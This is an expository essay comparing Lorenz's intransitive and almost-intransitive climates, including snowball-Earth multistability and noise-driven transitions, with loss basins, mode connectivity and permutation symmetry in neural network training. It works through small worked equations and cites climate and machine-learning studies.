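# Loss basins in neural networks compared with Lorenz's intransitive and almost-intransitive climates

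## Background: Lorenz's kinds of climate, and loss basins in neural networks

In 1968 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked whether the physical laws of an atmosphere, together with outside conditions such as the strength of sunlight, determine a unique climate. He doubted the usual assumption that they do, which implies that a climate changes only when something outside it causes the change. In his abstract, reproduced in the Science of Doom blog post *Ghosts of Climates Past Part Two Lorenz* (2013), he pointed out that some systems can have more than one climate under the same laws and conditions. He added that a system with only one climate in the very long run can still differ a great deal from one long stretch of time to the next, and suggested that the real atmosphere might be like that. "Climate may or may not be deterministic," he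 wrote in the 1968 paper, in a line that the Lorenz Center at MIT displays on its website, and he went on to say that we would probably never know for sure.

Training a neural network raises the same kind of question. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the function makes few errors on a set of examples. Two training runs that use the same examples and procedure but make different random choices can finish with very different numbers. Researchers picture the errors as a landscape over all possible settings of the numbers, with low regions, called basins, that are sometimes separated by high ground. Do the examples and procedure determine how the finished network behaves, or does chance select one of several possible outcomes? If chance does select the outcome, does that outcome last?

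The comparison is an inference from the similarity between the two questions, and similarity in form is weak evidence. The atmosphere keeps changing and its climate is a set of statistics, whereas a training run ends and leaves a fixed function. Whether the comparison is useful despite these differences depends on the exact definitions, starting with Lorenz's.

### Weather, climate and three kinds of system

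Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, began by distinguishing weather from climate. Weather is the complete state of the atmosphere at one instant, and climate is the set of statistics of a great many such states, including the average temperature, the spread around it, and how often frost comes in May. In an idealized mathematical system, one can take these statistics over an infinite time, but a climate defined this way cannot change. To give "climatic change" a meaning, Lorenz also allowed a climate to be the statistics over a long but finite span. He gave no single length for that span. Millennia suit the study of ice ages and decades suit agriculture, but he admitted that he found it hard to think of a fluctuation completed within a year or two as "climatic".

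Lorenz's definitions of the three kinds of system use both meanings. A system is *transitive* if its dynamics lead to one stable set of infinitely long-run statistics, wherever it starts. It is *intransitive* if two or more such sets are physically possible. The starting state then determines which one occurs, and that climate lasts forever. Lorenz remarked that which climate this will be may be a matter of chance.

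An *almost-intransitive* system is a kind of transitive system. It has only one set of statistics over an infinitely long time, but it keeps one set of statistical properties for a long finite time and then switches to another. *Chaos and Climate*, a teaching page from Iowa State University, quotes Lorenz's 1970 description of equations whose solutions behave one way for an extended period and then change, more or less abruptly, to behave another way for an equally long time. These equations can be extremely simple or very complicated.

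In an almost-intransitive climate, the starting state determines only which regime comes first. The system eventually leaves that regime, and its long-run statistics are the same from every starting state. This is easy to confuse with an intransitive climate, where the starting state selects the climate permanently. A short record is not enough to distinguish the two. If regimes last ten thousand years, someone who observes the system for a thousand will probably see one steady climate and no sign of another.

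Chaos is distinct from intransitivity. In a chaotic system small differences grow. Lorenz reported that in the large atmospheric models of his day, small errors generally doubled every two to four days. Two nearly identical atmospheres therefore soon have quite different weather, but they can still share every long-run statistic, in which case the system is both chaotic and transitive. The Iowa State page blurs this distinction by attributing almost-intransitivity to the whole class of equations that describe the climate. In the sentence it quotes, Lorenz claims only that some systems have the property.

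Lorenz also preferred to reserve the term "almost-intransitivity" for slow changes that arise from a process that does not obviously have to be slow. The sea surface, for example, warms and cools slowly, so weather statistics that follow it will also change slowly, and he preferred not to count this as almost-intransitivity. A lasting regime needs more explanation when every part of the system changes quickly than when a slow part sustains it.

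### One equation that can do all three

In 1976 Lorenz, in *Nondeterministic Theories of Climatic Change*, illustrated transitivity, intransitivity and almost-intransitivity with a simple difference equation, that is, a rule that gives the next value of a quantity from its present value. The following rule is offered purely as an illustration:

x′ = ax − x³

Here x is the present value, x′ is the next one, and a is a constant that represents the physical laws and outside conditions. A single value of x corresponds to the weather, and the statistics of a long run of values correspond to the climate. Flipping the sign of x flips the sign of x′.

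With a = 0.5, a start at 0.5 goes to 0.125, then to 0.061, then to 0.030, and continues towards zero. All other starts also lead towards zero, except those so large that the values run off to infinity. There is only one climate, so the system is transitive.

For larger a the values keep changing. The rule can be written as x′ = x(a − x²), so a positive value stays positive at the next step as long as it is below √a. The highest value the rule can produce from a state between 0 and √a is 2(a/3)^(3/2), which it reaches at x = √(a/3). This is below √a when a is less than 3√3/2, or about 2.598. Below that value of a, states that start between 0 and √a stay positive, and states that start between −√a and 0 stay negative.

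When a = 2.5, a sequence that starts at 0.5 goes to 1.125, 1.389, 0.794, 1.484, 0.441 and so on, and never turns negative. Starting at −0.5 gives the same numbers with minus signs. The system is intransitive because the same law with the same constant can produce either a climate with a positive average or one with a negative average, and whichever one occurs lasts forever.

A positive start can also lead to the negative climate. Because 1.7 is above √2.5 (about 1.581), the rule sends it to −0.663, and the state stays negative from then on. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a system ends in the same long-run behaviour, and the negative climate's basin contains both −0.5 and 1.7.

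When a is raised to 2.6, the highest reachable value is about 1.6136, slightly above the limit √a, which is about 1.6125. The state can now change sign, because if it comes within about 0.02 of x = 0.931, it goes just above the limit and then crosses zero. From 0.931 itself the sequence runs 1.6136, −0.006, −0.016, −0.042, −0.109. The state then moves over the full negative range until it comes equally close to −0.931 and crosses back. The interval that leads to a crossing is about 0.04 wide in a range about 1.6 wide, so if visits were spread evenly, the state would land in it about once in forty steps. The visits are not quite even, so this is only an order of magnitude. Each sign lasts long enough that an average over twenty steps will usually be clearly positive or clearly negative, but over a very long run the state spends equal time on each side. This is almost-intransitivity, and it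 arises here without any slow process in the rule.

A change of 0.1 in the constant turned permanent climates into temporary ones. Lorenz had warned about this kind of sensitivity in 1975. He wrote that changing an empirical constant whose correct value is uncertain can too easily turn a simple transitive model into an intransitive one, so we probably can't use very simple models to determine which kind of system the Earth is.

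### Evidence from fluids and from models of the Earth

Lorenz's categories also apply to real fluids. In dishpan experiments published in 1959, Dave Fultz and colleagues modelled the atmosphere with a rotating pan of water that had a temperature difference across it. Lorenz reported that these experiments include both transitive and intransitive systems. As an example of almost-intransitivity, he gave the cases in which the flow vacillates very slowly, with its pattern changing back and forth although nothing in the apparatus obviously explains why the changes are so slow.

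In 1975 Lorenz described it as unknown whether the atmosphere, oceans and solid earth together form a transitive or an intransitive system. He reported a conjecture that they are almost intransitive on a long time scale, with the glacial and interglacial climates as the two regimes and transitions that take up only a small fraction of the time. He added that if only catastrophes could cause those transitions, a model correct in everything except the catastrophes would be intransitive, and an ice age in it would never end. The large models that might have tested the conjecture ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time, so following one from an interglacial into a glacial period looked hopeless.

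By 1990 Lorenz had an argument against permanent climates on Earth. Even if the atmosphere would have two possible circulations under perpetual summer, the different heating in autumn and winter breaks up the established one, and the next summer may settle into the other, particularly if the winter in between was chaotic. He tested this in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* (Lorenz, 1990), using a model of the atmosphere with very few variables. Under perpetual summer the model was intransitive, with westerly winds that oscillated either weakly or strongly and kept whichever pattern took hold. Under perpetual winter it was chaotic. When the seasons varied, some summers had weak oscillations and others strong ones. Freire, Bonatto and colleagues (2008) later examined the intransitivity of the same model in *Multistability, phase diagrams, and intransitivity in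 the Lorenz-84 low-order atmospheric circulation model*.

The model is far too small to be evidence about actual summers, and Lorenz only speculated about a counterpart in the real world. But the same logic applies to other systems, where changing external conditions can destroy a regime that would be permanent under constant ones.

Larger models of the atmosphere can also have long-lived regimes. *Arctic Oscillation regime behavior in an idealized atmospheric circulation model* describes a three-level model of the Northern Hemisphere in perpetual winter. The model has two significant circulation regimes, which correspond to the two phases of the Arctic Oscillation, a seesaw of air pressure between the Arctic and the middle latitudes. According to the study's full title, these regimes are due to almost-intransitivity. Perpetual winter removes the seasonal disturbance that Lorenz's 1990 argument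 relies on, so the regimes could persist more easily in the model than they would in the real atmosphere.

The most thoroughly studied case of competing climates is a planet that could be either warm or frozen over. Ice reflects sunlight, so more ice cools the planet, which produces still more ice. Climate scientists call this the ice-albedo feedback, albedo being the share of light that a surface reflects. A colder surface also radiates less heat to space, which counteracts the feedback. *Stochastic Snowball States in Planetary Climate* (Vu and Wettlaufer, 2026) recounts how Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers each built a simple model of the planet's heat budget in 1969 to study how an ice-covered and an ice-free Earth could both be stable under the same conditions. A partly ice-covered state lies between the two, and once its ice area fluctuates beyond some threshold, the planet moves to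 one of the stable states.

*Edge States in the Climate System* (Lucarini and Bódai, 2016) explains why the two climates overlap. The warm climate can exist above one threshold of sunlight and the snowball climate can exist below a second, higher threshold, so both are possible between them. In the model Lucarini and Bódai used for a later study, the thresholds are about 0.965 and 1.06 times the present sunlight. If the sun slowly dims past 0.965, the warm climate collapses into a snowball. Restoring today's sunlight does not bring the warm climate back, because the snowball persists until sunlight reaches 1.06. An undisturbed model between those thresholds is intransitive by Lorenz's definition, though climate scientists now more often call it "multistable".

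Geological evidence points to at least two long global glaciations, or "snowball" periods, on the real Earth, around 630 and 715 million years ago (Margazoglou, Grafke and colleagues, 2020, *Dynamical Landscape and Multistability of a Climate Model*). Minerals directly on top of the glacial layers suggest that carbon dioxide built up to immense levels before the ice melted. This is evidence that snowball and warm climates can exist under the same conditions, because otherwise the planet would have thawed long before carbon dioxide rose so high. The thaw also illustrates that a climate that would last forever under constant conditions may end when those conditions change.

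The number of stable climates is less settled. Margazoglou and colleagues ran two versions of one model. When the ocean carried heat from low to high latitudes, the model had the familiar warm and snowball states. When only the atmosphere carried heat, a third stable climate appeared, with an ice-free band extending about 20 degrees either side of the equator and surface temperatures above 10°C within it.

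Moinat, Marshall and Brunetti (2026), in *Competing climates of the present-day Earth*, found five climates in a model with the present continents. The model couples atmosphere, ocean, ice sheets and vegetation, and they ran it for many millennia. Four of the climates exist at the pre-industrial carbon dioxide level of 280 parts per million: a snowball, a "waterbelt" with only a strip of open ocean at the equator, a warm climate like ours, and a hot one in which the Atlantic overturning circulation has collapsed. Under identical conditions, the hot climate's sea surface is 2.86°C warmer on average than the warm climate's, and it has about a twentieth as much sea ice in the Southern Hemisphere. The fifth climate, a cold one much like the last ice age, exists only at about 220 parts per million or less, so in this model the glacial climate does not coexist with ours at the same carbon dioxide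 level. That seems to count against the old conjecture that glacial and interglacial regimes alternate under unchanged outside conditions, though one model can hardly settle the question.

Papers also disagree somewhat about how general these results are. *Gen-EBM* (2026), which presents a heat-budget model for rocky planets, concludes that competing stable states are a robust feature of planetary climates, even if the exact thresholds vary from model to model. Ji and Abbot (2025), in *Snowball Bistability Vanishes at Moderate Orbital Eccentricity*, are more doubtful about planets unlike ours. They simulated a planet with no continents and stretched its orbit, which makes the seasons stronger. Once the eccentricity, a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle, reached 0.2 to 0.3, the snowball climate stopped being stable and only the state with open water was left. (Earth's eccentricity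 is 0.0167, so this result doesn't cast doubt on Earth's own two stable climates.) Bigger seasonal swings melt more ice than they freeze, because summer heat melts ice directly at the top, while new ice in winter has to form at the bottom, where the ice above insulates it. The preprint had not yet gone through peer review.

The parallel with Lorenz's seasons is an inference, and a loose one. In his model the seasons made the summer regimes alternate, while on this planet they eliminate one climate altogether. In both cases, a climate that would be permanent under steady heating does not last when the heating varies.

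### What noise does to a permanent climate

Random disturbances can also move a system from one climate to another. In *Transitions across Melancholia States in a Climate Model*, Lucarini and Bódai (2018) used a simplified model of Earth that has both a warm and a snowball climate, and varied its sunlight at random. With fluctuations of 1.5%, averaged over a century, the model switched between the two climates 92 times in about 60,000 simulated years. It spent about 35% of the time in the warm climate and about 65% in the snowball climate. With stronger fluctuations of 1.8%, it switched 73 times in about 27,000 years.

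This model is intransitive without the noise. Adding the noise makes it keep each climate for centuries or longer before changing, and its very long-run statistics no longer depend on where it started. An almost-intransitive system behaves this way, although applying Lorenz's term to the noisy model is again an inference from the definitions. Lorenz had suggested in 1975 that the first models to turn ice ages on and off successfully might well include random numbers.

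An obvious worry is that random numbers will produce any climate you like if you wait long enough. The answer is in how long you have to wait. For weak noise the average waiting time τ follows

τ ∝ exp(2ΔΦ/σ²)

where σ is the strength of the noise and ΔΦ is the height of the barrier that the system must cross to leave its present climate. Since σ enters squared and inside an exponential, a modest cut in the noise lengthens the wait enormously. Lucarini and Bódai checked this with slightly weaker average sunlight, 0.98 of today's, by starting 50 runs in the warm climate at each of several noise levels and timing the escapes. At 0.5% noise the average wait was about 5,200 years. At about 0.3% they predicted some 12 million years. A climate can therefore be temporary in principle and permanent for every practical purpose, and between the two there is only a difference in the amount of noise.

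The transitions also follow a narrow route. Between the warm and snowball climates lies an unstable one, with ice down to the middle latitudes, and a small push can send it to either one. Lucarini and Bódai call such unstable climates Melancholia states and found that the transitions pass through them, much as a traveller crosses a mountain range at a pass.

Margazoglou and colleagues point out that geological, biological and astronomical changes keep reshaping the Earth's climate landscape, so the real climate never just moves at random over fixed valleys and passes.

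### Two kinds of climatic prediction

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. A *prediction of the first kind* concerns how the climate's statistics will change over time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. A *prediction of the second kind* concerns how the statistics depend on conditions, such as what the climate would be like with twice the carbon dioxide. This second kind does not involve the order in which things happen, and it still makes sense when "climate" means statistics over infinite time. It also does not predict whether the carbon dioxide will double.

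Lorenz observed that somebody planning for the next century wants a forecast in time, but may lack the skill to make one and have to settle for a forecast of how the climate depends on conditions. Lasting regimes make forecasts in time easier. For example, predicting that the next ice age will not have begun a hundred years from now is an excellent forecast. An almost-intransitive climate may be highly predictable in this way, though Lorenz thought that whatever makes forecasts in time easier makes it harder to work out how the climate depends on conditions.

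When a system has more than one possible climate, tiny differences between states near the boundary of two basins of attraction decide which climate follows. In Lucarini and Bódai's model, this boundary is a fractal, folded so finely that no realistic measurement could determine which side a nearby state is on. They conclude that near the boundary there is in practice no predictability of Lorenz's second kind.

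### How a neural network trains

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns them into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple fixed functions. Large language models have billions of weights. The whole list of weights, written θ, can be treated as one point in a space with one dimension per weight.

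The *loss*, written L(θ), is the number that training reduces, and it measures the network's error on given data. The standard method is *stochastic gradient descent*. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out the slope of the loss on that batch with respect to every weight, and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

θ′ = θ − ηg

where g is the slope and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Because each batch is only a sample, its slope differs somewhat from the slope on all the data, and this difference acts as noise. A training run is thus a sequence of states with a rule for the next one, plus random disturbances. Lorenz's vocabulary at least has something to attach to.

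The random choices come from a *seed*, a number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same program again with the same seed produces the same network, apart from differences caused by hardware. With a different seed, the same data and procedure produce another network. Researchers can therefore start over with networks as often as they like, which nobody can do with the Earth.

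Training often comes in two stages. *Pretraining* uses a large, general body of data, such as text with some words hidden for the network to fill in. *Fine-tuning* starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Runs that train from scratch with different seeds begin at unrelated points, whereas fine-tuning runs from one pretrained network begin at nearly the same point. In fine-tuning, the seed affects only the order of the examples and the few weights added for the new task.

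After training, researchers test the network on examples it has not seen. Test data of the same kind as the training data are *in-distribution*, and data that differ from them systematically are *out-of-distribution*. If every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, a network that responds to the animal's shape and one that responds to the green background will both do well on further photographs from the same pasture. They will respond differently to a cow on a beach. Both rules are compatible with low training loss, so two training runs can produce networks that perform equally well on an ordinary test but differ on out-of-distribution data.

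### Loss barriers and basins

To ask whether two trained networks lie in the same region, researchers walk in a straight line from one to the other and watch the loss. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two lists of weights and let α run from 0 to 1. The point (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ is then a blend of the two networks, weight by weight. The *loss barrier* is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − (1 − α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

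The barrier is the largest rise of the loss along the line above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Subtracting this average keeps a steady slope between a better network and a worse one from counting as a barrier. If the end losses are 0.10 and 0.30 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.90, the rise at that point is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. In practice, one computes the loss at a number of points along the line and takes the largest rise. The result depends on the data used to compute the loss, so the barrier on training data may differ from the barrier on test data.

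Two trained networks have *linear mode connectivity* if there is no appreciable loss barrier on the straight line between them. A *basin* is a set of networks joined by such lines. What counts as "appreciable" is a matter of judgement, as in this small example. A network with one input x and two weights u and v outputs uvx, and the right answer is always x. The loss is (uv − 1)², which is zero wherever uv = 1. This curve has two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

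The networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss. The network halfway between them, (0, 0), always outputs 0 and has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. But (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, so a barrier between two sets of weights does not prove that the networks behave differently.

The networks (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all lie on the positive branch. Along a straight line, the barrier between the first and second is about 0.016, and it is the same between the second and third. Between the first and third it is about 0.32, twenty times as large, although a curved path along uv = 1 joins them with no loss. With a tolerance of 0.05, each neighbouring pair has linear mode connectivity, but the outer pair does not. Whether the three networks share a basin therefore depends on the tolerance and on whether every pair must be connected by a straight line.

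The basins that researchers find with the barrier formula also differ from basins of attraction, because they contain only networks that have already trained well. Suppose the little network starts at (2, −1), where its loss is 9, and gradient descent takes very small steps without noise. The weights end near (1.82, 0.55), on the positive branch with zero loss. Every start with u + v above zero ends on the positive branch, and every start with u + v below zero ends on the negative one. A start exactly on the dividing line goes to (0, 0), the pass between the two branches. The two halves of the plane are the basins of attraction, and they include many points with a very high loss.

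## How a trained network could have several climates

No author seems to have applied Lorenz's three categories to the training of neural networks, so applying them here is an inference that joins two separate literatures. Some work comes close. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) treats both climates and loss landscapes as landscapes of attractors, the states towards which a system tends. Farid's *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) matches fifteen concepts from the study of changing systems to the behaviour of language models, and marks each match as proved, measured or conjectured. The fifteen include basins of attraction and escape under noise, but not transitivity.

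### A training version and a deployment version

The comparison can be set up in two ways. In the training version, the weights change, and the climate is the long-run behaviour of training. In the deployment version, the weights are fixed, each answer is a piece of weather, and the climate is the statistics of many answers.

| | Atmosphere | Training version | Deployment version |
|---|---|---|---|
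| Changing state | Winds, temperatures and so on | The weights | The input and the answer |
| Laws and outside conditions | Physics, sunlight | Data and training procedure | The fixed weights and the kind of input users send |
| Weather | The state at one instant | The network at one training step | One answer |
| Climate | Long-run statistics of the weather | Long-run statistics of the weights, or of the answers they produce | Statistics of many answers |
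| What selects the climate, if several are possible | The starting state | The initial weights and the noise | The training run that produced the weights |

The weights appear in two different rows, which connects the versions. Farid describes training and text generation as processes running on separate clocks. Training changes the weights, and generation then uses them without changing them, so the weights are the state of the first system and become the law of the second. Two deployed networks that behave differently are therefore systems with different laws, which Lorenz would not have called intransitivity. Any intransitivity would be in training, where the same data and procedure can lead to either network.

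### A training run that follows the cubic rule

The rule x′ = ax − x³, which has permanent climates at a = 2.5 and temporary ones at a = 2.6, is itself a training procedure. Farid considers a network with a single weight u and the loss

L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4

This loss is zero at u = 1 and at u = −1, with a hump of height 0.25 between the two valleys. Gradient descent with step size η gives

u′ = (1 + η)u − ηu³

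Substituting x = u√η gives x′ = (1 + η)x − x³, which is the cubic rule with a = 1 + η. The constant a, which stood for sunlight, is now set by the step size η.

With small steps, the weight slides into the valley on its own side and stays there. Farid reports that the bottom of a valley becomes unstable at η = 1, and that the weight starts hopping between the valleys at about η = 1.6. The cubic rule gives the exact threshold for hopping, 3√3/2 − 1, or about 1.598. The training run is intransitive below this threshold and almost-intransitive just above it.

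A real network has up to billions of weights and is trained with noisy steps, so one equation in one variable is no evidence about real training. It does prove that the category can depend on the training procedure as well as the landscape, because the category differs between η = 1.5 and η = 1.6 while the landscape stays the same.

### Statistics of the weights or statistics of the answers

Suppose the network outputs u²p for an input p, and the right answer is p. Its loss has the same two valleys, but u = 1 and u = −1 give identical answers. An observer would see two permanent climates in the weights but only one in the answers.

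Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction for real networks, without using Lorenz's names, in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*. They did not expect the long-run averages of the weights to be independent of the starting point, so in Lorenz's terms training would be intransitive in its weights. But they assumed that the long-run average of the loss on any given example is the same from almost every starting point, which would make training transitive in its losses.

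To support this assumption, they trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, four times on a standard collection of small photographs, with a constant step size of 0.01. The weights moved through different regions in each run, but the test accuracies settled into the same pattern of fluctuation. This is rather weak evidence, because two networks that are both right 90% of the time can be wrong about different photographs.

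An earlier paper, *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020), found that a network's outputs lose correlation with their earlier values considerably faster than its weights do. This is consistent with the outputs having one climate but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't imply it. For example, the cubic rule at a = 2.5 scrambles its values within a few steps, yet they never change sign.

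Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, found direct evidence that runs differ in their answers. They trained pairs of image classifiers from nearly identical weights, and the two classifiers in a pair disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. Starting them even closer together did not reduce the disagreement. Some of it could be weather, since a run that is still fluctuating when it stops will also differ in some answers from its own slightly earlier snapshots. A fair test would compare the disagreement between runs with the disagreement between late snapshots of one run.

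### Where the comparison strains

**Basins defined by straight lines need not be basins of attraction.** In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) define basins by straight lines, and they acknowledge an extra assumption when they place any two networks without a barrier in the same basin. Ly and Gong use basins of attraction instead, and sort the finished image classifiers by which neurons have dropped to zero, without using straight lines.

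The two definitions can disagree in either direction. At η = 1.6 the hump between u = 1 and u = −1 still stands, so there are two straight-line basins, but the weight visits both and neither valley has a basin of attraction of its own. For the opposite case, give the network a second weight w that multiplies an input q, and let q be zero in every training example. The loss doesn't depend on w, so gradient descent never moves it. All values of w lie in one flat, connected region, yet each run keeps forever the w it started with. (Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. That would pull w to zero from any start, and the system would be transitive in w.)

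Lorenz's categories concern statistics over infinite time, which no training run can provide because training stops. The step size also usually shrinks during training. Farid lists changing step sizes and changing data among the weak points of treating training as a dynamical system, because the update rule then varies from step to step.

Shrinking the step size during training can also make a network settle permanently in a climate it would otherwise have left. In the one-weight network with a step size of η = 1.6, a weight at 0.736 jumps to 1.276 and then to −0.005. Reducing η to 0.1 just after the first jump makes the weight settle at 1, while reducing it one step later makes the weight settle at −1. The final network then looks like one of two permanent climates, although the weight was still moving between them when the step size changed. Chandramoorthy and colleagues similarly warn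 that a step size that vanishes quickly can force the weights to converge to arbitrary points, whatever the loss there.

Climate scientists also study systems whose rules change. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) uses the small model Lorenz used to study the seasons, and confirms that chaotic winters disturb the more regular summers. Training with large steps and then small ones is a bit like a winter followed by a summer, but training normally has only one of each, so no second phase of large steps disrupts the final regime.

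*The Evolution of a Non-Autonomous Chaotic System under Non-Periodic Forcing* (2023) describes an approach to defining climate under steadily rising greenhouse gases that replaces the infinite-time average with a collection of simulations from different starting states. The climate is then the spread of states across the collection at a given date. Researchers can do the same with many training runs. But the simulations are supposed to have begun so long ago that their starting states no longer affect them, and a training run has no such remote past. Pooling the runs also hides whether each network would keep its rule forever or occasionally switch, which is the difference between Lorenz's intransitive and almost-intransitive climates. If half the networks follow one rule and half follow another, the pooled statistics are the same in both cases.

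In an intransitive system, the starting state determines which climate the system settles into. A new random seed changes both a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so either may be responsible when two seeds lead to different networks. Kwok and colleagues separate the two by holding the entire sequence of random choices fixed and changing only the initial weights. Training is then deterministic and its outcome depends only on the starting point, so Lorenz's definition applies more cleanly. The reverse experiment, with the same initial weights and many data orders, would show how much the order affects which network results.

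Training noise also differs from random variation in sunlight because it can disappear, while sunlight keeps varying whatever the climate is. In the network that outputs u²p, the loss on every example has zero slope at u = 1 and u = −1, so every batch has zero gradient there and the noise disappears. The weights of a network that fits all its examples exactly can stop changing in this way, but if the network can't fit them all, its weights will keep fluctuating as long as the step size isn't reduced.

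**Deployed weights normally stay fixed, while a climate keeps evolving because each day's atmosphere produces the next.** A deployed classifier doesn't remember one photograph when it labels the next, so any trend in its answers comes from the photographs. It can't drift into another regime unless somebody trains it further. A language model does feed its own words back in while writing a text, and it can get stuck repeating a phrase. Farid analyses these loops as wells that the model can escape through random word choice. But these regimes exist only within one answer, and a new conversation starts without them.

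**The barrier is measured on familiar data, but the behaviour of interest appears on unfamiliar data.** Kwok and colleagues report barriers on the training loss because they are interested in the landscape in which training takes place. That is sensible for their purpose, but it leaves out how the networks behave on unfamiliar data. Suppose the one-weight network outputs u²p + uq, again with q at zero throughout training. The networks in the two valleys then have equal loss and identical outputs on all familiar data, but when q is not zero, one outputs p + q and the other p − q.

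Here a barrier happens to separate the two behaviours. If the independent weight w replaces u in the second term, w = 1 and w = −1 give the same pair of answers with no barrier between them. The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* argues from a real case, grokking, that basins are a poor guide to what a network computes. In grokking, a network first memorizes its examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly.

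### What would put training in each category

Training would count as transitive in its answers if long runs from different starts, under one constant procedure, all arrived at the same statistics. Runs should then disagree with one another no more than late snapshots of a single run do. The check has to include unfamiliar inputs, because low loss nearly guarantees agreement on familiar ones. Training would be transitive in this sense if, as one view holds, separate basins are one solution with its neurons reordered. Only the weights would then differ permanently, as with u = 1 and u = −1 in the network that outputs u²p. Removing the barrier by reordering neurons would support this view, but the w example shows why the answers need checking as well.

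The view that fine-tuned networks settle on several distinct solutions corresponds to intransitivity in Lorenz's sense. Supporting it would require runs that differ systematically in how they answer unfamiliar inputs, and that keep differing when training continues far beyond the usual stopping point without a reduction in the learning rate. The clearest test would use the same training noise in every run and show that the starting weights determine the outcome.

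Nobody can watch a run forever. Lucarini and Bódai had the same problem with their snowball climates, so they timed escapes at stronger noise to estimate the wait at weaker noise. In training, smaller batches would increase the noise. Larger steps would too, but they can also change the category outright, as happens in the one-weight network at a step size of 1.598. If escapes appear at high noise and become exponentially rarer as it falls, the outcomes are temporary in principle, even if an escape at normal settings would take longer than any training budget allows.

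To be almost-intransitive, a network trained with the data and step size held constant would have to keep one pattern of answers for a long time, then switch to another within the same run. Over a much longer time, it would have to spend the same share of its time in each pattern wherever it started. The view that the basins are connected, and that noise keeps a run in one part of the connected region, fits this category best. A low-loss path makes a switch possible, but a run may never take it. If no run ever does, the system is intransitive even though its basins are connected.

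Two kinds of change could be mistaken for almost-intransitivity. The first is a change with an outside cause. If a network switches regimes just as the step size is cut, the switch could be spontaneous or the cut could have caused it. Lorenz warned of the same ambiguity in 1975. People might attribute a spontaneous change of regime to the slowly varying sea surface, or miss a real effect of the sea because a spontaneous change cancelled it out. The second is a change that happens only once. Grokking looks like a long regime followed by an abrupt transition, but if the network never goes back to memorizing, the system would be transitive with a slow start, because the first regime takes up a vanishing share of an infinitely long run.

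## First view: the separate basins are one solution with its neurons reordered

Training runs that end in different basins may still have found the same function. In the network that outputs u²p, flipping the sign of u gives a second valley with identical outputs. Most networks have far more such copies, because reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the output. If all the separate basins are copies of this kind, training can end at many different sets of weights, but they all compute the same function, which corresponds to a single climate.

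### Why one network has so many copies

A neuron is one of the sums that a layer computes, together with the weights that lead into and out of it. A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orderings. If each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order, so the network computes the same function. This is called *permutation symmetry*. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million orderings, and the counts for separate layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 orderings, compared with their upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

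The smallest example is a network with two neurons that outputs |x|, the absolute value of x. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight and adds the two products. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the first neuron outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and the sum is |x|. With input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights, the two neurons' outputs are swapped and the sum is still |x|.

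The average of these two networks has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs zero everywhere. If the test inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0 for both networks and 1 for their average. Swapping the neurons of the second network makes it identical to the first, which removes the barrier. As with the two branches of uv = 1, the barrier separated networks that compute the same function.

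Random initial weights make every ordering of the neurons equally likely, so a run that ends in one reordered copy could just as easily have ended in any other. Two runs that learned the same function would almost never have their neurons in the same order, and the straight line between them would usually pass through weights with high loss. So we should expect barriers between independently trained networks even if training always led to the same function, the equivalent of a single climate.

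### The conjecture that there is only one basin

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) proposed what they called a bold conjecture in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. They conjectured that if a network is wide enough, stochastic gradient descent nearly always ends in one particular set of solutions. The neurons of each network in that set can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of the networks.

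They first measured the barriers without reordering any neurons. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had a barrier of only 0.017 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two much deeper image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, had barriers of about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version. Random guessing is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% of the time with a hundred, so blends of these deeper networks were apparently no better than guessing.

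Trying every ordering is infeasible for networks of a useful size. Entezari and colleagues could do it for one hidden layer of up to 16 neurons, and 16 neurons already have about 2 × 10^13 orderings. As an indirect test, they made copies of one trained network by randomly shuffling its neurons, then compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between independently trained networks. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier were very similar and changed in the same way with width and depth.

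They also tried a search that makes random changes to the ordering and keeps those that help. On MNIST it sometimes removed the barrier completely. On VGG and ResNet it failed, but it did just as badly on shuffled copies of a single network, where a perfect reordering exists. Its failure on independently trained networks was therefore no evidence that they differed by more than the order of their neurons.

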